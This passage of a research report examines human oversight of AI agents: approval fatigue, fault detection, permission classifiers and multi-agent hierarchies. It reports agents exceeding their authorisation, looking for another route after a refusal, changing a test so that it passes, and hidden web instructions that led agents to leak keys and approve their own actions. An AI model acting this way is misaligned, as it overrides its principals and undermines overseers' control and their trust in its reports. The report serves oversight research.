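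However, the "initiative" was a single message, written in advance and delivered at a fixed point. In practice, people can choose when to speak. An engineer who wants to tell a coding agent about a rounding rule can wait until it reaches the payment code. The experiment is better evidence that correct information can do harm at the wrong moment than that people shouldn't volunteer it.

### Supplying missing information

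HAS-Bench favours human participation by design. The models that screened its tasks rejected any that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete in the same way without a person. The 8.4 points therefore estimate what a person adds when a task needs one, and the average for ordinary work could be much lower.

People often help by supplying information the agent lacks. In one airline task, a customer wants the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but the request doesn't mention economy. Working alone, the agent keeps the customer's business-class cabin and fails. When it can ask the customer questions, it checks the cabin and gets the booking right. A more capable model might have guessed economy from the word "cheapest", but only the customer could confirm it.

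Wu and colleagues excluded customer service from their test of human initiative because the customer holds key information from the start, and bargaining because the task is hardly defined without the other party. For the same reasons, comparing human participation with full automation is unfair in those two domains, which contain 252 of the 397 tasks. Coding and research are a fairer test of what else a person can add, because the agent receives the assignment at the start.

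To separate the channels, Wu and colleagues opened them one at a time for GPT-4.1. The table gives the share of tasks it had failed alone that it then solved:

| What the task required | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only the person had | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Meeting unstated requirements | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Reconciling several people's wishes | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
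| Repeated checking and correction | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Adapting to a changed goal | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

Clarification worked best when the agent lacked facts or requirements, and feedback worked best when the agent had to revise its work. The two were close when facts were missing, because a person who sees a wrong answer can then supply the missing fact. Opening all three channels did worse than the best single channel in every row except the last. The groups are small, though. Only 18 tasks in the benchmark involve a changed goal, so one task changes that row's result by at least five points.

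Control alone also recovered 11% to 33% of the failed tasks, although it mainly lets a person permit or refuse actions. Some replies to permission requests may have carried information, and some tasks may have succeeded simply because the agent tried again.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype puts the user on a team with agents that browse the web, read files and run code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a test on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, again with a model playing the user. The agents alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, they answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

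Some of this large gain may come from the simulated user often having access to the answer, and the user was also more involved than it first appears. It commented on the team's plan before work began and supplied an answer when the team produced none, which happened on 18% of the questions. The written plans available to the user often contained the answer, which it sometimes gave away despite instructions to guide the team indirectly.

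A second simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and raised the score to 42.6%. The team asked this user for help on only 4.3% of the questions, so most of the 12-point gain must have come from the user's comments on plans or its own final answers. On a different set of GAIA questions, the team scored 42.5% without any user when its agents ran on o4-mini. The match may be a coincidence because the questions differ, but upgrading the agents might have produced the same improvement.

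The best evidence from real people comes from Shao and colleagues, who recruited 99 participants for 150 sessions with agents. For each task, they compared the joint result with what the agent produced alone from the opening request. The joint result won 86% of the comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for surveys of related research. With 50 sessions per task, the true rate for the surveys could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%.

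The agent working alone never learned what the person liked, which put its travel plans at a disadvantage. Participants also criticised drafts and took 21–32% of their actions directly in the shared document or workspace. The win rates therefore reflect both the information people provided and the corrections they made. The study didn't measure whether participants prevented harm.

The agent could keep working while a person took part. In a smaller test, 70% of professional travel planners and data analysts preferred a version in which they and the agent could both act at any time over one in which they took turns with the same agent. This suggests that the engineer could answer a coding agent's question about rounding while the agent works on other parts of the module.

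### Finding faults

A simulated person's description includes what counts as an acceptable result, which makes faults easier to recognise, but real reviewers have to find the faults first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how well reviewers find faults.

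In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and approve important actions. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

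Nobody ran these tasks without a person, so the results don't show whether participants made the work better or worse. They do show that most tasks can still end with wrong results when people have several opportunities to intervene. The tasks and many of the participants' remarks match those in the *Magentic-UI* user study, which appears to describe the same sessions and so shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

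The second experiment tested whether a summary of the agent's work would help people judge a finished answer. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a short text with links to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's record. In the third experiment, each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

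| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise in correct judgements amounts to two out of 48. It came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers with the new display, which they had done twice with the original. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a detection rate of 54%.

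The experiment is too small to show that the new display saves time, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The evidence that the display increases misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger. If the increase is real, the display has a hidden drawback, because an engineer who feels sure about a faulty module has less reason to test it again.

These experiments continue older research on people who make decisions with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

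People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On another task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

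If coding agents become better than the engineer at judging whether a module is correct, letting her overrule them could make the code worse. But the evidence for this comes from a different kind of work. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and most tasks offered a fixed set of options. In tasks that involved creating something, the person and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as a hierarchy does, and their results were also inconclusive.

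The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found only ten in which participants were told whether their answers were right. A typical participant made 30 judgements in one session without this feedback.

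When the AI explained its advice and participants never learned the right answers, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants received explanations and were told the right answers, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the confidence interval includes zero. No experiment varied whether participants were told the right answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Still, it gives the company a good reason to tell the engineer which of the modules she approved later failed. Otherwise she could review all 400 without learning how good her judgement is.

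### Preventing harm

Accuracy says little about harm, because one deleted database can matter more than a hundred badly formatted pages. Few of these studies measured safety at all, and none measured how much harm real people prevented:

| Study | People | Agents | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated | One or several, without separate results | Information, quality, and whether agents got approval |
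| Shao and colleagues | Real and simulated | One | Information and quality together |
| *Magentic-UI*, question test | Simulated | A team | Information and quality together |
| *Magentic-UI*, attack test | No separate test of human decisions | A team | Harm, with several protections at once |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Real | A team whose work appeared as one record | Quality |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Real | Mostly an AI adviser | Quality |

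The most striking safety result comes from HAS-Bench, where equal partnership raised the safety rate by an average of 26.9 points on the 35 tasks that involved a protected action, such as changing a booking. Across five models and 175 pairs of runs, that is a net gain of about 47 safe runs.

A run counts as safe if the agent takes no protected action without prior approval. Under full automation nobody can give approval, so an agent passes only if it takes no protected action. It fails even if it changes the booking exactly as the customer wanted. Part of the 26.9 points therefore follows from this definition of safety, and the published figures don't show how much.

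The comparison of channels has the same problem. GPT-4.1 was safe in all 35 tasks when it could only request control, but in 51% when it could only ask for clarification and 54% when it could only get feedback. The clarification and feedback channels cannot record an approval, so again the agent could pass only by avoiding protected actions.

The perfect score shows that the agent, or the software around it, reliably sent protected actions to the person first. This matters because an engineer can't refuse a deletion she doesn't know about. But the score measures only whether the agent had permission, so it would be the same if the person approved every request without reading it. A harmful action counts as safe if the person approved it.

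Requiring permission didn't make the agent more useful either. With only the control channel open, the agent scored 38.6% on these same tasks, the lowest of the seven channel combinations Wu and colleagues tested. With all three channels open, it scored 47.4%. An agent that must ask permission before changing a booking still has to find out which flight the customer wants.

*Magentic-UI* comes closer to measuring harm. Its developers exposed the agents to 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for AI models, and none succeeded. By default, the system asks the user before any action that can't be undone, and a model decides whether to ask in doubtful cases. The agents also run in a sealed-off environment, with a browser that holds none of the user's passwords.

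The developers then switched the protections off. The fake updates and similar tricks still failed, but hidden instructions got the agents to send out private access keys and search the user's email for login codes. Because the developers removed all the protections at once, the test can't show how much the approvals contributed. It also doesn't show how often real users would have approved a harmful action, though the sealed-off environment would have limited the damage if they had.

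One of the successful attacks got an agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions. Requiring an engineer's approval to delete customer records therefore doesn't protect them if the coding agents can press the approval button themselves.

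## Why do people miss errors they are placed to catch?

Even if the agents can't press the approval button, the engineer could still lose the customer records by approving the wrong command herself. Experiments in which researchers plant faults for people to find suggest this would happen often.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the engineer does.

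Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent as it took 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group had to allow or refuse every action.

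| Study | Reviewers | Fault to catch | How common it was | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | One request per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew some Python | A hidden defect in code | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third experiment | 12 technology employees | A wrong answer | Half of the answers | 54% |
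| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | An action nobody had asked for | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

The detection rate was lowest where the fault was rarest. The tasks differ too much to show that rarity was the reason, but the pattern is worrying, because harmful commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in any of these experiments.

Small errors are harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the scores a three-agent system gave to teaching videos. They caught 55% of planted errors when the score was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores.

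### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Some of this drop may come from testers who click quickly, since they are more likely to reach 50 requests. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, it isn't the main reason people missed the commands, because about 83% of the testers who saw one early also approved it.

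In ordinary use, people accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% when it argued for letting an automated check approve most actions.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose the coding agents send the engineer 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. She would approve 97% whether she read every request and refused exactly those 30 or refused 30 at random, but the random refusals would catch only about one harmful request. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since better agents would make fewer requests that deserve refusal.

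Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans they saw. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and users see far fewer plans than commands. But users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faults they catch.

Even an alert person can find a permission request hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

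Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. After a refusal, agents also look for another way to proceed, so an engineer who refuses a deletion may have to recognise and refuse it again in other forms.

Reviewing finished code tires people as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than it did before AI began writing code, while 24% disagreed. About half said they had less patience and focus for reviews.

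In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of habituation in the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

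Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as deeply. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the agents' code improved, reviewers would have found less to comment on and approved more of it, however closely they read. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

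The number of requests isn't the whole problem, since people in Yan's experiment didn't make better decisions when they got fewer of them. A second group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action (always allow, always ask, or never allow). They answered about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action.

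They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, the result gives the engineer a reason to doubt that fewer requests alone will make her more careful.

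### Can more review prevent less harm?

Turan takes the opposite view of the same problem and assumes that fatigue depends directly on how often the system asks. In the model from Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a program called a guard scores each proposed action for risk. It lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the others to a person. This reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, *C*. Each further review then lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. At her ℓ-th review, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

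*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through.

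In this model, extra reviews do harm when the added actions are mostly safe and use up attention that the reviewer needs later for dangerous ones. Fatigue alone would not make extra reviews harmful. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so extra reviews would still help on average if all actions were equally likely to be dangerous.

Suppose the coding agents make 125 requests in a day, and 25 harmful ones are spread evenly among them. A guard can send the engineer the 25 requests that look riskiest, the 50 that look riskiest, or all of them, and the rest go ahead without review. With invented figures for the guard and Turan's formula for the engineer, the results are:

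| Requests she reviews | Harmful ones among them | Her average detection rate | Harmful ones she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 12.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 87% | 17.4 |
| 125 | 25 | 48% | 12.1 |

The reviewer does best when the guard sends her 50 requests. With 25, the guard lets too many harmful requests through without her review, and with 125, she is already tired when most of the harmful ones arrive. Someone who wanted a harmful request approved could tire her out with harmless ones first.

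The model's downturn follows from its assumption that reliability declines, as Turan points out. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers yet, and Turan calls for a human study to do so. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at about 17%, far below the model's 100%. The model also leaves out recovery during breaks.

The test actions also needed review far more often than actions in ordinary work do, in 83 of 125 cases by Turan's own labels. Such labels are debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one judged 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

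### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output over evidence that contradicts it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed it in their study. In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order and believed the agent's log, which listed three new items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

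People who accepted wrong answers in these experiments often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong.

The defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues show how a check can miss an error. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero, but an engineer reviewing a payment module has to think of that test herself.

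Participants left 43 hidden defects in place, for different reasons:

- In 29 cases, they relied on the supplied check or added only generic ones, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
- In four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

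Only five of the 43 cases could therefore be automation bias in the strict sense, and some of those people may have misread the output. Researchers also use the term more broadly for relying on a system instead of looking for independent evidence, which describes the 29 cases well. The distinction matters for the engineer because a clearer display of contrary evidence won't help if she never produces any.

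She can't rely on her own confidence as a warning either. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases. Time spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't, although part of the difference must be the time the repair took.

Experienced developers use similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. This saves time and is often right, but it fails if the agent has changed the test, as the coding agent did with the date-handling test in the migration.

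### When a request passes through several agents

In a hierarchy of agents, evidence of an error may be lost before it reaches the person overseeing them. Suppose an engineer tells the lead agent not to delete old records until the legal department confirms that this is allowed. The lead agent shortens this to "convert records, delete old copies, legal check outstanding". A coding agent then asks to delete the copies "as planned", which looks to the engineer like a routine step in a plan she has already approved.

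*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines several ways a restriction can weaken as one agent hands work to another. A summary can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat. If a plan and its deadline come before the restriction, the restriction can look like a change to work already in progress. An agent that passes on an unresolved approval can turn someone's duty into an optional check. Past approval of a similar case can also take the place of permission for the current one.

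*AppSci-Bench* (2026) studied language models building software through a lead agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the lead agent had a detail that the coding sub-agent needed but did not pass it on. In tasks about checking compliance with rules, these builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The study could count only missing field names, so its count leaves out less obvious losses, such as a forgotten reason for a rule.

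Delegation can also make an agent's choice look like a person's instruction. As Anthropic explains, a sub-agent receives the lead agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks authorised. If the lead agent decides on its own to delete old records, a reviewer who sees only the sub-agent's conversation will find a clear order to delete them.

Logs don't necessarily show afterwards whether a person authorised an agent's action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which every agent in the chain has a valid identity, but no record connects the final action to what a person authorised. If an agent deleted records in such a system, an auditor could identify the agent but not tell whether anyone had wanted the records deleted.

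More levels could make these problems worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that an agent rewarded for getting approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which is not quite the same as learning to do the task. If each level does this to the one above, the errors add up unnoticed. The paper does not measure this effect, and none of these works counted how often a person approved something harmful because context was missing. But the engineer can reduce the risk with little effort by having each deletion request quote her original restriction exactly.

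### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but without that work they become less able to do so. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when most needed.

The migration is a good example because the framework is new to the engineer too. If agents convert the first 390 modules, she may have to diagnose a serious fault in the 391st without having written a module in that framework.

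Bainbridge wrote about industrial automation long before coding agents existed, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the application to code review as an analogy. There is better evidence that skill helps people catch faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part.

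It is less certain that working with agents erodes people's skill at reviewing. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93% of respondents said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. These answers show people pass up chances to learn. To show that they get worse at reviewing, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over months or years, and none of these studies did.

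### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents, as developers now design them, lead users to take shortcuts when checking the agents' work. A user has to judge an agent's work while doing her own job, and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages arrive faster than she can read them. Taking shortcuts gives her less practice in critical judgement, which makes her more dependent on shortcuts.

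Developers often train models on people's reactions, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could teach agents to produce more of it, making faults even harder to notice.

Experiments give good support for the first part of this argument, showing that people take shortcuts and miss faults. The evidence for a long-term decline comes mostly from people's own reports, studies of AI-assisted writing and research into other kinds of automation. The feedback loop is plausible but untested.

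Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Applied to the migration, they could look like this:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The engineer writes down what a deletion should affect before she reads the agent's explanation |
| Fewer and better-chosen decisions | She reviews a complete batch of related changes instead of each command |
| Monitoring of the reviewer | The company plants known faults and sees whether she finds them |
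| Training and practice | She regularly converts a module without agents |
| Limits on workload | She takes breaks and shares long reviews with a colleague |
| Better-designed roles | The company doesn't judge her by how many modules she releases |

Breaks alone would probably not help much, because even with no fatigue, the testers in Anthropic's study would still have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

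Planted faults might keep the engineer alert as well as test her, but perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after an obvious failure. When one faultless task separated the failure from the hidden defect, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference may be exaggerated. If it is real, the company would have to plant faults very often to keep her alert.

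Feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The remedies have drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to evaluate staff. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. Engineers may therefore look for ways to turn off any friction their company adds.

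Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents the way they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which gives the objection some support. They may be saving their attention for when it is needed.

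But users who interrupt agents more often don't necessarily stop more harmful actions, since they may also interrupt because they have changed their minds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers who watch agents and interrupt them review approval requests less closely.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, but stronger programmers were better at it. With only 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience with agents, and participants worked on finished code rather than supervising a running agent. A direct test would be to plant harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time.

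## What can agents check on a person's behalf?

An engineer can't read 10,000 requests attentively, but she can have agents answer most of them. In the migration, a classifier (here, a model that only decides whether to allow or block an action) could check commands before they run, and the lead agent could check each module before merging it. The engineer would then receive only the cases that the classifier or the lead agent escalated.

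At the largest scale, people have little choice but to delegate checking to agents. Anthropic's 30,000 agents make over 370 decisions a second. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take 3,700 people working at all times.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a series of checks. Anthropic describes how an action passes through them:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, unless a rule is so broad that it would let any code run.
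2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case and either confirms the block or lifts it.
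5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

A command to delete customer records would reach the third step. There the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The classifier therefore can't be talked into a bad decision by the agent, and it never sees instructions hidden in a web page. But it also can't check facts, such as whether an agent asking to delete "batch 7" looked up that batch number or made it up.

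In a hierarchy, the classifier also checks each task as the lead agent hands it to a sub-agent, and can refuse the handover. This is the best time to catch a task that was the lead agent's own idea, because the sub-agent will treat it as the user's instruction. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. If the classifier finds a problem, it can only attach a warning to the result, which the lead agent still receives.

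### Missed risks and false alarms

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. "Overeager" actions serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

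The 17% comes from about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The engineer could make the same mistake when a coding agent asks to delete records "as planned".

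Auto mode still blocked far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers refused (89% versus 14%), and it did no worse in long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

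The commands in the tester study were also clearly dangerous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harder outside test, with 128 scenarios that differed in how much an action would affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%).

The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the first two steps let them through. The classifier saw 91 actions that it should have caught and missed 64 of them, or 70%. A better classifier would still not have caught the other 51, almost half of the misses. In the migration, auto mode would have let the coding agent change the date-handling test without a check, because the test file was inside the project.

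OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gap by design. It works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit project files and run local commands. A second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from its own use:

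| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but testers found ways to trick it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't serve as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox.

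### Checking finished work

Agents can also take over much of result review. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each code change. Changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51%, while reviewers had no more time than before. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and Meta merged more than 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed.

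That doesn't make the system 50 times better than a human reviewer. If it accepts the safest changes and leaves the difficult ones to people, the ones it accepts would cause fewer incidents even if it never found a fault. For a fair comparison, Meta would have to randomly assign some changes to human or automated review.

At OpenAI, an agent reviews every pull request. OpenAI accepts that this agent will miss a few more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because it believes engineers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. This makes sense when the agent is an extra check. But if the company in the migration replaced the engineer's review with such an agent, nobody would catch the faults it missed.

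### Where should the checks go?

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee, 2025) compared three ways to check the work of a team of agents that answered questions about Wikipedia articles. One agent classified the question, another looked up information and drafted an answer, and a third condensed the draft. In the first setup, the system checked only the final answer. In the second, each agent checked its own output and tried again if the check failed. In the third, the system could skip checks when it was confident in the information it had found.

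| | One final check | A check by every agent | Checks on low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |
| Helpfulness (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Checking every step took nearly five times as long and hardly changed the quality of the answers. It made the agents' reasoning easier to follow, which would help an auditor. But the experiment used only 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers that the agents could find in the text. A language model gave the scores, no people took part, and nobody measured harm directly. Because a wrong answer couldn't cause irreversible damage, the experiment can't show how much a check before an irreversible step would help.

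The extra time also matters less when agents can work in parallel. Suppose checking every step doubled the time each coding agent needs for a module, from 30 minutes to 60. In the queueing model, the engineer's output with ten agents would fall from 11.5 to 8.4 modules an hour, but with twenty agents it would recover to 11.9. The company would pay for more agent time, but that probably costs less than the engineer's time.

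### Why can a team be less careful than one agent?

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents were less safe than a single agent on most of their tests, even when a lead agent checked its sub-agents. More review didn't reliably help.

In their main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The agents learned from 400 synthetic records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

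No program could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. A budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients, so even a perfect program would miss half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

The researchers compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by a team of agents on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight coders, much like the lead agent and ten coding agents in the migration. The manager split the work into eight modules, and the coders couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

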